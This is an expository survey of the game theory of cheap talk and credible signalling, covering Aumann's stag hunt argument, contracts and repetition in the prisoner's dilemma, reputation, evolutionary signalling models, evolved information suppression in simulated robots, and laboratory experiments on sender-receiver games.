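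Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag too, because that gives her 9 rather than 8. Artemis then also does best by hunting stag, so her promise is self-committing.

But suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits, so she still wants Calliope to believe her promise to hunt the stag. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, because Artemis would make it whatever she planned. Aumann concludes that it carries no information about what she will do.

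Calliope also needs to be very confident in the promise to act on it. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from the stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from rabbits. The stag is better only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from rabbits, which makes hunting rabbits the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. According to Garrido-Merchán, agents that learn independently and with some noise select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff. Without messages they can trust, such learners would probably hunt rabbits.

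Aumann's conclusion depends on a lone rabbit hunter getting 8, more than the 7 each hunter gets when both hunt rabbits. Suppose a lone rabbit hunter got only 6, perhaps because two people can drive rabbits towards each other. Artemis would then want company when she hunted rabbits, so falsely promising to hunt stag would lower her payoff. The game would still be a stag hunt, but "I will hunt stag" would pass both tests.

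Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. A possible reason is that it's not clear why Artemis would have decided on rabbits in the first place. If she expects Calliope to believe her, the stag gives her 9 and rabbits give her 8, so lying costs her 1. She has a reason to hunt rabbits only if she thinks Calliope will doubt her. The argument is therefore strongest against a speaker who made up her mind before speaking, and weaker against one who decides afterwards. Even so, doubt can sustain itself just as trust can. If both hunters expect the other to ignore the promise, both will hunt rabbits. (Aumann's conjecture has since gone to the laboratory, in *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, among other studies.)

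### The prisoner's dilemma and binding contracts

Farrell and Rabin describe the prisoner's dilemma as a joint project in which each partner chooses how hard to work.

| Susan / Roberto | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort gives each partner 1 more, whatever the other does. If Susan promises high effort and Roberto believes her, she gets 8 by breaking the promise and 7 by keeping it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself.

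Roberto would do better with low effort even if he knew that Susan would keep her word. Calliope only had to believe Artemis to want to cooperate, but Roberto would need different payoffs.

A binding contract can provide them. Suppose both partners sign one that imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who puts in low effort.

| Susan / Roberto | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |
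| Low effort | 6, 5 | 4, 4 |

High effort is now better by 1 whatever the other partner does, so both work hard and nobody pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. Both would sign, since they get 7 instead of 6, provided the contract takes effect only when both have signed. Someone also has to be able to observe effort and collect the penalty. The promise is then hardly needed, because Roberto can work out what Susan will do from her payoffs.

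The penalty can also be internal. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2017) models partners who promise each other effort and can suffer a psychological cost if they break their word. With the payoffs above, a partner who has promised high effort will keep the promise if breaking it feels worse than losing 1. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate as long as the other person does, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. An agent trained only on the payoffs in the first table has no such psychological cost or preference for cooperation.

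### Repetition

If Susan and Roberto keep working together, their future payoffs can partly replace a contract. Suppose each follows a *trigger strategy*, working hard until the other slacks and then putting in low effort forever. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

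A partner who always works hard gets 7 in every round, for a total of 7/(1 − δ). A partner who slacks immediately gets 8 in the first round and 6 in every later round, for a total of 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Working hard throughout | Slacking from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.8 | 35.0 | 32.0 |

Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from slacking while the other works (8), R is the payoff when both work (7), and P is the payoff when both slack (6). If T were 9, the threshold would be 2/3.

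Each partner must also be able to see what the other did, and they must not both know in advance which round is the last. If they did, both would slack in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they would have no reason to work hard in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Repetition also gives talk a purpose again, because both partners slacking for ever remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that the partners choose between the trigger strategy and permanent low effort. Their total payoffs are:

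| Susan / Roberto | Trigger strategy | Always low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy | 35, 35 | 29, 32 |
| Always low effort | 32, 29 | 30, 30 |

This is a stag hunt with the same structure as Aumann's. A promise to follow the trigger strategy is self-committing, because a player whose promise is believed gets 35 by keeping it and 32 by slacking. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to slack also benefits from being believed, getting 32 instead of 30. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that agree to restrict their output. They add that an invitation to cooperate would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

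However, Roberto needs much less confidence than Calliope did. The trigger strategy is his better choice if he thinks Susan will follow it with probability above 1/4, whereas the hunters' threshold was 7/8. Farrell and Rabin also note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the law on this. Invitations to collude can evidently work without being self-signalling.

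### Reputation

Players may cooperate even when they know which round is the last, if they are unsure about each other's motives. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small doubt about the players' payoffs to a finite game in which, in theory, reputation had no role. A player could then gain by acting in a way that maintained the doubt.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies this idea to trust. One agent has to decide whether to rely on another whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by its conduct. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. The theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts and when an agent gains by exploiting its reputation.

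For example, suppose an adviser may be either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an opportunist. The opportunist earns 1 each round the client trusts her, and loses that trust for good if she lies. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying honest is worth 10 to her. She won't lie to gain 5, but she will lie if a rare chance to gain 20 comes along, even if the client has seen only honesty until then.

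Suppose the client starts out thinking the adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an opportunist. If he believes an opportunist would have had a 20% chance of lying in each round, then five honest rounds raise the probability that the adviser is a friend to 75%. But if the stakes were so small that an opportunist would have told the truth anyway, the probability stays at 50%, however many rounds there have been. A long record of honesty about small matters is therefore little evidence of what the adviser will do when a lot is at stake.

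Reputation only partly substitutes for commitment, because it works only while future trust is worth more than the gain from betraying it now. A sufficiently large contractual penalty works even in the last round. Past actions can still be more useful than promises, as *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports for human players in games where they have no theoretical reason to believe talk.

### The secret handshake

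Susan, Calliope and the client all think about whether to believe what they hear. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, shows how signals could lead to cooperation without anyone thinking about credibility at all. In evolutionary models, members of a large population meet at random, and the strategies that earn more become more common. The process can be followed with Aumann's stag hunt payoffs:

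1. Everyone hunts rabbits and earns 7. Anyone who tried hunting stag would do it alone and earn 0.
2. A few mutants appear who give a new signal that costs nothing and that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and rabbits with everyone else. If they make up a share e of the population, they earn 7(1 − e) + 9e on average, or 7 + 2e. Everyone else still earns 7.
3. The mutants spread until everyone gives the signal, hunts stag and earns 9.
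4. A mimic now appears who gives the signal but hunts rabbits. It earns 8, less than the others, so it dies out.

The population reaches the outcome that Aumann thought talk could not bring about. As he said, mimics profit from a false signal, since they earn 8 when they meet a stag hunter and would otherwise earn 7. But honest signallers earn 9 from the same meeting. The danger is greatest early on, because mimics do better than stag hunters if stag hunters make up less than 7/8 of signallers, the same threshold as before.

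According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the handshake also works only if the rest of the population either does not see the signal or has nothing to gain from seeing it. And it needs a signal that nobody is using. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) points out that a bad equilibrium can survive if the population already sends every available signal some of the time, because the newcomers then have no way to recognise each other.

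In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake fails at the last step. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, the population goes through the following stages:

| Who makes up the population | Average payoff | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors who give no signal | 6 | Handshakers, who cooperate only with each other, earn slightly more and spread |
| Handshakers | 7 | A mimic who signals and defects earns 8, so mimics spread |
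| Mimics | 6 | The signal no longer brings any benefit, so defectors without it can return |

*Observations on Cooperation* describes this return to the starting point, after which the cycle can begin again. Robson therefore says a population can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently. The signal reliably predicts cooperation and benefits everyone while handshakers dominate, but it predicts nothing once mimics have taken over, so the code never becomes a stable convention.

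Robson is more optimistic about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where he thinks his argument makes the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". This fits the table for repeated play above, in which a mimic who always slacks would earn 32 among trigger players earning 35. But for signals that may lower the sender's payoff, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* shows only that cooperation occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare. That fraction could be well below 100%.

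### The number of available signals

Even with a single optional signal, there are eight possible strategies. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) sets them out for a prisoner's dilemma in which players can either stay silent or announce that they will cooperate. A strategy specifies whether to make the announcement, what to do if the other player makes it, and what to do if the other player doesn't.

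These eight strategies include some that a verbal account of promises would easily miss. For example, a player can stay silent, cooperate with other silent players and defect against anyone who announces cooperation. In a population of mimics, who all announce cooperation and then defect, silence is the unused signal and can serve as the new handshake.

With n signals there are n · 2ⁿ strategies, so three signals give 24 and four give 64. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, examined the effect of increasing n in a finite population whose signals have no meaning at the start. Individuals come to respond differently to different signals, and the share of time the population spends in each state can be calculated exactly. Santos and colleagues found that having more signals benefits cooperative strategies and helps cooperators avoid being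 cheated.

The likely reason is that mimics have to copy the signal that cooperators are using. Once mimics have made a signal unreliable, cooperators can switch to another, and a larger vocabulary gives them more to choose from. This makes cooperation more common but does not make any particular code last.

Simulations in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* show a similar turnover in the prisoner's dilemma. At any moment some signals are rare, so a strategy of cooperating with players who send them is seldom used, does little harm to the players who have it, and can spread. About half of the responses in the population's strategies were cooperative, and signal frequencies fluctuated widely. But most of the time, the most common outcome was one player cooperating while the other defected. The signals helped players coordinate, often in a way that benefited one player and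 harmed the other.

Players must also be able to respond to signals without losing much payoff. In the model of *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), strategies that respond to the other player's signal carry a payoff penalty. If the penalty is high enough, these strategies disappear, and the contest is again between players who always cooperate and players who always defect.

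## Simulated evolution when sender and receiver disagree

Equilibrium theory can show that an informative code would be stable once everyone used it, but not whether a population would reach that point. Evolutionary models track the population over time. In some models, the population never reaches an informative equilibrium even though one exists, and in others it keeps exchanging information without being at any equilibrium.

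### The replicator equation

Most of these models use the *replicator equation*. Imagine a very large population of senders and another of receivers. Each member has a fixed strategy and plays against random members of the other population. Strategies that earn more than their own population's average become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. For senders, the equation is

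ẋᵢ = xᵢ · (πᵢ − π̄)

where xᵢ is the share of senders using strategy i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share is changing, πᵢ is the strategy's average payoff against the current receivers, and π̄ is the average payoff of all senders. Receivers follow the same equation with their own shares and payoffs. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, because nothing in the equation invents new strategies. Luck plays no part either.

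*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) uses a coin-toss game in which the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed. The sender sees the toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if this guess is correct, and the sender wins if it is wrong.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, half the senders lie, and 60% of receivers believe the message they get. Liars earn 0.6 and truth-tellers 0.4, so the average is 0.5 and the share of liars grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. Once liars are in the majority, disbelievers earn more than believers and start to spread. When disbelievers are in the majority, truth-tellers earn more than liars and spread in turn, and the cycle continues.

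The populations cycle forever. The product of the four shares (liars, truth-tellers, believers and disbelievers) never changes, so the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. The table follows half a cycle, starting with 50% liars and 10% believers. Mutual information is between the toss and the guess.

| Liars | Believers | Correct guesses | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 0 bits |
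| 18% | 18% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 18% | 82% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0 bits |

The other half of the cycle is the same, except that most senders are liars. Reports carry information almost all the time, but over a full cycle receivers are right exactly half the time, as they would be without any reports.

### Common interest and the evolution of communication

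In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) applied the replicator equation to random games of the same kind they had earlier searched for equilibria. A sender's strategy assigns one of three messages to each of three states, so senders have 3³ = 27 possible strategies, as do receivers.

The common interest score, C, can take ten values in such games. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 games at each value and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for a total of 15 million runs. At time 1,000 they averaged over the senders and receivers to get a single code for the population. They counted a run as communication if the mutual information between state and act was above 0.001 bits.

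The share of runs with communication rose at every step from C = 0, where it was tiny, to C = 1, where communication was by far the most likely outcome. Communication never evolved in 165 of the 1,500 games at C = 1, and these were exactly the games in which one act was best in every state.

The ten shares correlated at 0.999 with the earlier study's shares of games with an informative equilibrium. Any two series of ten rising numbers will correlate strongly, but 0.999 is still impressive because the studies counted different things. A game can have an informative equilibrium that hardly any population reaches, and if such games had been common, the two series could have diverged.

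Martínez and Godfrey-Smith counted how many runs passed information, so a run with 0.01 bits counts the same as one with a perfect code, which has 1.58 bits. Their abstract, however, describes C as strongly predictive of the amount of information. They also did not check whether populations had settled by time 1,000, though they say casual inspection suggests many had reached an equilibrium or a cycle.

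### A cycle between opponents

At C = 0, where the sender and receiver have completely opposite rankings, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report that signals still carried information in ten thousand out of half a million runs. Their design implies 1.5 million runs at each value of C, and they do not explain the difference. Communication was rare with either total, occurring in 2% of runs with theirs and about 0.7% with the larger one.

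None of these runs was approaching an informative Nash equilibrium. The lowest value of C at which any run did so was 0.22. The two studies together found 24 games with C = 0 that have such an equilibrium. In each of these games, some starting points led to lasting communication, but none led to the equilibrium. The runs probably didn't reach these equilibria because both players have to randomise in them. Veller and Hayward (2018), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, point out that only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable when each role has its own population, and an equilibrium in which players randomise is never strict.

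Most of the informative runs at C = 0 went round in cycles instead. Here is the game that Martínez and Godfrey-Smith examine most closely, with the sender's payoff first:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

After a couple of hundred generations, nearly all senders use message B in state 1 and message A in state 3. In state 2, some use A and some use B. Receivers always answer B with act 3, but some answer A with act 1 and others with act 2. (A few senders use the third message, which receivers treat like B.) The cycle then runs as follows:

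1. Few senders use A in state 2, so A usually means state 3. Receivers do better by answering it with act 2, which gives them 62 in state 3, than with act 1, which gives them 26. Act 2 spreads.
2. Act 2 is worth 99 to a sender in state 2. More senders therefore start using A in that state.
3. A now often means state 2, where act 2 gives receivers only 1 and act 1 gives them 95. Receivers switch to act 1.
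4. Act 1 is worth nothing to a sender in state 2, whereas B would bring act 3 and a payoff of 62. Senders go back to using B, and the cycle starts again.

The receivers' shares lag the senders' by about three time units. The mutual information between states and acts stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout.

The turning points follow from the payoffs. Receivers prefer act 1 once more than 38% of senders use A in state 2, and senders in state 2 prefer A once more than 63% of receivers answer it with act 2. If both shares were exactly at these values, nobody would have a reason to change, so this point is an informative Nash equilibrium. The populations circle it without reaching it.

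Surprisingly, both sides gain a little from communicating. Over a full cycle, senders average 36.6 and receivers 47.5, compared with 35.7 and 45.7 if receivers ignored the messages and always chose act 3, their best single act.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith explain how opponents can have a common interest in this game. When a sender uses A in state 3 and sometimes in state 2, the receiver has to choose one response to that bundle of states. Their preferences over bundles can agree even if their preferences in each state are opposed. At one point in the cycle, C rises from 0 to 0.66 when calculated for the senders' bundles, and to 1 if the receivers' mixture of acts 1 and 2 also counts as a single act. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith acknowledge that this common interest is not a fixed feature of the game, because either side can undo its bundle by changing its behaviour.

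### What mutation changes

Communication at C = 0 disappeared when Martínez and Godfrey-Smith gave each strategy a 0.5% chance of mutating into one of the other 26. The share of runs with communication still rose smoothly with C, but no run at C = 0 carried information at time 1,000. Every strategy could mutate into every other, which kept all of them present at low levels. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith leave open whether a more selective pattern of mutation would let some communication survive at C = 0.

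In another of Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's games, behaviour looked chaotic but kept returning to a perfect code, with 1.58 bits of mutual information, until at least time 60,000. These returns depended on some strategies recovering from shares far below one in ten billion, which would be impossible in a real population of a million. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith treated any strategy below one in ten billion as extinct, the perfect codes no longer appeared.

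Mutation can also help stabilise communication. Huttegger and colleagues discuss costly signalling games with a partly honest equilibrium, in which senders sometimes signal unreliably and receivers sometimes ignore the signal. Under the replicator equation, populations spiral towards a surface and then circle the equilibrium on it. With a small rate of mutation, nearby populations converge to a point close to the equilibrium. In simulations without mutation, a sizeable share of starting points led to partial honesty and surprisingly few to full honesty. With signal costs, these populations had a mixed outcome that could withstand mutation, unlike those in the cheap-talk games at C = 0.

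### Chaos in a zero-sum game

Even at C = 0, the players' interests are not completely opposed. Elliott Wagner examined a game of complete conflict in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), where every gain for the sender is an equal loss for the receiver. The payoffs resemble those of rock-paper-scissors, and sending a message does not reduce the sender's payoff. Huttegger and colleagues use this game to show that information can pass from sender to receiver even when no equilibrium conveys any.

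Under the replicator equation, the populations' behaviour is chaotic, so two populations that start almost identically can soon look very different. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer had already found the same type, Hamiltonian chaos, in two players learning rock-paper-scissors. In their zero-sum version, the players' strategies could follow a simple or complex path depending on where they began.

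Huttegger and colleagues attribute the behaviour in Wagner's game to a "strange attractor", a complicated region that draws in nearby paths. That seems to be the wrong term, because in Hamiltonian chaos nearby paths do not converge on a smaller region. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that every zero-sum game has a unique global attractor. But this attractor can be the whole set of possible populations, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so the theorem does not imply that behaviour settles down.

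Wagner's result shows that cheap talk between complete opponents can be informative. It does not show that they can have a convention, because each population has a reason to exploit any pattern in the other's behaviour. The two populations also cannot both gain, because their payoffs always add up to the same total.

Mutual information alone would not reveal the difference, because it varies by only 0.02 bits in the cycle described earlier, and a graph of it would look much like that of a settled code. The better test is whether each message keeps its meaning. In that cycle, A always rules out state 1 and B always rules out state 3, but the chance that A means state 2 keeps changing. The code is therefore partly settled, even between players with opposite rankings, whereas in the coin-toss game no part of the code is settled.

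### Small populations

Chance affects a population of a hundred much more than an infinite one. Veller and Hayward studied its effect in a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with 100 senders and 100 receivers. The state is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver can choose 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The payoff formulas are the same as in the original game.

Members of each population copy successful strategies from one another and very occasionally try a new one at random. New strategies are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over before the next appears, so nearly all the time, all senders share one strategy and all receivers share another. This let Veller and Hayward calculate how much time the populations spend in each combination of strategies in the long run.

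| Bias | Codes that dominate in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A separate message for each state |
| 0.4 to 1 | Partly informative codes, mostly with one message for state 0 and another for states 1 and 2 |
| Above 1 | Uninformative codes |

When bias is low, these populations leave the babbling equilibrium because senders lose nothing by changing a code that receivers ignore. In a population of 100, a new sender strategy that does as well as the old one has a 1% chance of taking over, so the senders drift from code to code. Eventually they reach an informative one, and a receiver who happens to interpret it correctly earns more than the others and is likely to be copied.

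Leaving a fully informative code is much harder, because exaggeration initially lowers the sender's payoff. For example, a sender might report state 0 as state 1 but otherwise be honest. Under the formula that Veller and Hayward use, this strategy has a chance of taking over of less than one in a hundred million at a bias of 0.2, and about one in 800 at a bias of 0.45.

This probably explains why the fully informative code loses its dominance at a bias of about 0.4, although it remains an equilibrium up to 0.5. By contrast, the main partly informative code remains dominant up to a bias of about 1, even though it stops being an equilibrium at 0.75. Veller and Hayward rightly conclude that their results broadly support Crawford and Sobel's preference for the most informative equilibrium, though the match is inexact for both codes. The results also supply a process for reaching that equilibrium,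 which the original theory lacked.

An example from Huttegger and colleagues departs even further from equilibrium. The state is high 40% of the time and low 60% of the time. The receiver wants its act to match the state, while the sender always wants the high act. The average payoffs are:

| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pools, receiver always chooses low | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Honest code | 0.88 | 1 |
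| Sender always sends the message for "high", receiver believes it | 1 | 0.4 |

The honest code is not an equilibrium, because the sender gains by always claiming the state is high. Even so, a small population with rare mutations spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. The sender gains 0.40 by moving from pooling to honesty but only another 0.12 by moving from honesty to exaggeration, so the population tends to enter the honest code faster than it leaves.

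In this model, every member sends and receives equally often, so those who switch to the honest code gain in both roles. That should make honesty easier to reach than it would be between separate groups of senders and receivers. Larger populations also spend less time signalling, and an infinite population following the replicator equation would transfer no information in this game.

### Liars and believers in a finite population

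The coin-toss game of Vieira and Fontanari looks very different in a finite population. Their senders and receivers don't mutate and change strategy only by imitation. A player compares its payoff with that of another member of its own population and, if the other did better, may copy it, with a probability that increases with the difference in payoff.

At first the populations follow the cycle closely. But chance pushes them away from it until one strategy dies out, and without mutation that strategy cannot come back. Soon all senders share one strategy and all receivers share one of their own. The average time this takes grows only in proportion to population size.

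The side with less at stake usually wins, where a side's stake is the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing. If senders have more at stake, they copy one another faster and usually become uniform first. Receivers then win whether the senders all tell the truth or all lie, because they learn to believe or disbelieve them accordingly. If receivers have more at stake, they usually become uniform first and the senders win. As the population grows without limit, the probability that the side with less at stake wins approaches one. With equal stakes and an even start, the four possible endings are equally likely.

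Mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit in all four endings, including the two in which every guess is wrong. But none of the endings is a stable convention. The losing side would do better with its other strategy and keeps losing only because no one is left using that strategy for others to copy. A single mutant would have a good chance of restarting the process.

The results therefore differ from those of Veller and Hayward's model for two reasons. Their players have fairly similar interests when the bias is small, whereas the coin-toss players always want opposite results. Their populations also keep trying new strategies, so a code has to survive repeated challenges to dominate in the long run. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their result favours subtle, low-risk manipulation on social media, but that is a big step from a model in which the losing side cannot try new strategies.

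### Robots competing for food

The models so far fix the messages and the possible responses in advance. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, left more of this to evolution. Their simulated robots lived in colonies of ten and searched an arena for food. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. The robots could also emit blue light, which had no meaning at the start. Each robot's genome set the connections of a small neural network that controlled the robot's movements and its light.

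Floreano and colleagues studied colonies of ten robots. Robots that found food could help others find it by lighting up, but at most eight could feed at once. They varied whether colony members were genetically similar and whether they selected whole colonies or individual robots for reproduction. They ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations. Communication evolved readily when colony members were genetically similar and selection acted on colonies.

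When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to emit blue light away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 repeats the others were still attracted to it. These colonies found less food than colonies whose robots could not produce blue light. The robots were passing information, but receivers would have done better without it, so this is manipulation.

The attraction to blue light probably dates from the earliest generations, when robots emitted light more or less at random. Successful robots gathered at the food, so there was more light there, and robots that followed it found food faster. The light could become a useful clue without any robot intending to inform the others.

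Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. Robots again competed for space around the food. Once robots had evolved to use each other's light to find food, those that stayed dark while feeding had less competition, so selection quickly favoured concealment. After 500 generations, about 60% of the robots never emitted light near the food.

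But the robots never evolved to conceal the food completely. As they emitted less light near it, the light became a less reliable guide and others had less reason to follow it, so a robot that did light up attracted fewer competitors and lost less. The selection pressure to suppress information therefore weakened until it only just balanced the new mutations that restored information. The populations ended up conveying little information and signalling in a wide variety of ways.

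### Memory and foresight

The robots and the members of these model populations inherit or copy a strategy and do not revise it by reasoning about the agents they communicate with. They also do not remember who deceived them, so the models cannot show whether reputation or the threat of losing future cooperation would keep senders honest. An agent with a memory could stop listening to one liar and still use messages from other senders.

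The results carry over more easily to simple learners than to agents that plan. Huttegger and colleagues note that urn learning comes to resemble a version of the replicator equation as balls accumulate in the urns. But the cycle between opponents depends on each population responding to the other's recent behaviour, and a receiver who could predict the senders' next change would respond before it happened. In the apparently chaotic game of Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, receivers at one stage failed to exploit a fully informative code because the strategy for doing so had died out. A receiver able to reason about the payoffs could have worked out that strategy again.

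## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike the simulated populations and robots, people can remember earlier rounds and work out what others are likely to do. Experimenters have tested people in the same sender-receiver games, usually students who play anonymously over a computer network and are paid according to their results. Only some of these experiments let the players use ordinary language.

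### Codes from empty symbols

In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998), Blume, DeJong and colleagues had groups of six senders and six receivers play a version of Lewis's game for 20 rounds, with new random pairs each round. There were two equally likely states and two messages, A and B. If the receiver chose the right act, both players had a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Otherwise they got nothing. The right act was act 2 in state 1 and act 1 in state 2, so a player who linked A with "first" could not tell whether it meant the first state or the first act. After each round, everyone saw which states the senders had faced and which messages they had sent.

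Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, give the averages over 15 groups:

| Round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that fit a signalling system | 48% | 65% | 74% | 88% | 95% |

Eleven groups had a perfect code by the last round. In another version, each player saw the messages under private labels, which removed every hint about what they might mean. All three groups that played this version had a perfect code in round 20.

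The groups learned gradually, though they could have been much quicker. Once one message had come up more often in state 1, everyone could have used it for state 1 from then on and kept the other for state 2. People learned much less well when the experimenters withheld the group's history.

Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *David Lewis in the Lab*, also withheld the history but let people play longer. With two equally likely states, about 80% of outcomes fitted a signalling system by round 60. When one state was much more common than the other, no signalling system emerged in four of eight sessions. With three equally likely states, one emerged in only three of ten. Urn learners have trouble in the same two situations. But the people who didn't reach a signalling system had not settled into partial pooling as urn learners do. Their play was still messy, and 60 rounds may have been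 too few.

### When interests partly conflict

One variation in the 1998 experiments gave senders a reason to dislike the signalling system, although it was still an equilibrium. Fewer groups reached it, and some ended up pooling.

In *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001), players had 20 rounds of a game with common interests, then 40 rounds of a game with some conflict. There were three states and five acts, and the messages were either meaningless or numbers that recommended an act. The experiment used three versions of the conflict. In the mildest, senders in two of the states preferred the fully informative code. In the next, only senders in one state did, and in the last, there was no fully informative equilibrium.

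Senders conveyed information in all three games, whether or not the messages already had meanings. Blume and colleagues had predicted that players would tend to give state 3 its own message and group states 1 and 2 together, because senders in state 3 and senders in the other two states did not want to be mistaken for each other. The data never contradicted this prediction, and the split was cleaner when the messages already had meanings.

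The last game had the most surprising result. Blume, Lai and Lim illustrate that game's incentives with a simpler one that leaves out state 3. The sender's payoff is listed first.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In every equilibrium, the receiver ignores the messages and chooses act 3. If the receiver acted on honest reports, a sender in state 2 would get −1 and would do better by claiming to be in state 1.

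In the experiment, senders in state 1 asked for their favourite act and still got it every time in the last five rounds. Some senders in state 2 asked for the same act. Others asked for their own favourite, act 3 in the table, which revealed their state. Receivers could then have exploited them by switching to act 2, but many did as they were asked. Blume and colleagues call this "sucker behavior".

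The table suggests why the pattern lasted. Receivers gain by granting requests for act 1 as long as fewer than half of the senders in state 2 make them. Those senders have little reason to request act 1 while receivers also grant requests for act 3, which gives the senders 2 rather than 1. If all requests were honest in this sense and receivers granted them all, both sides would average 2.5, compared with 2 in equilibrium. So a code can convey information, persist for 40 rounds and benefit both sides without being an equilibrium. It is still not a stable convention, because any single receiver would earn more by exploiting the senders who reveal state 2.

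### Informativeness as the bias grows

Blume, Lai and Lim describe the first test of the Crawford–Sobel predictions, by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995). Four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds with four states and four acts. When the bias was smaller, senders conveyed more information, and receivers chose acts that fitted the state better and earned higher payoffs. At the larger biases, however, no equilibrium could explain how people behaved.

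Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a larger experiment with students in Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned up to 110 points, and fewer the further the number was from the state, while the sender wanted a number higher than the state by the amount of the bias. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. Because the states are two apart, a fully informative code is an equilibrium up to a bias of 1. Above a bias of 2.5, babbling is the only equilibrium.

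Cai and Wang measured information by correlation, which is 0 for babbling and 1 for a perfect code. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation predicted by the most informative equilibrium, and the second is the correlation they found.

| Bias | State and message | State and act | Sender's points | Receiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 106 / 99 | 110 / 102 |
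| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 90 / 89 | 95 / 94 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 72 / 75 | 87 / 84 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 29 / 37 | 72 / 66 |

Every measure falls as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. Cai and Wang call the excess information in the messages *overcommunication*, and later experiments have repeatedly found it. In *Cheap Talk Games*, for example, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese players.

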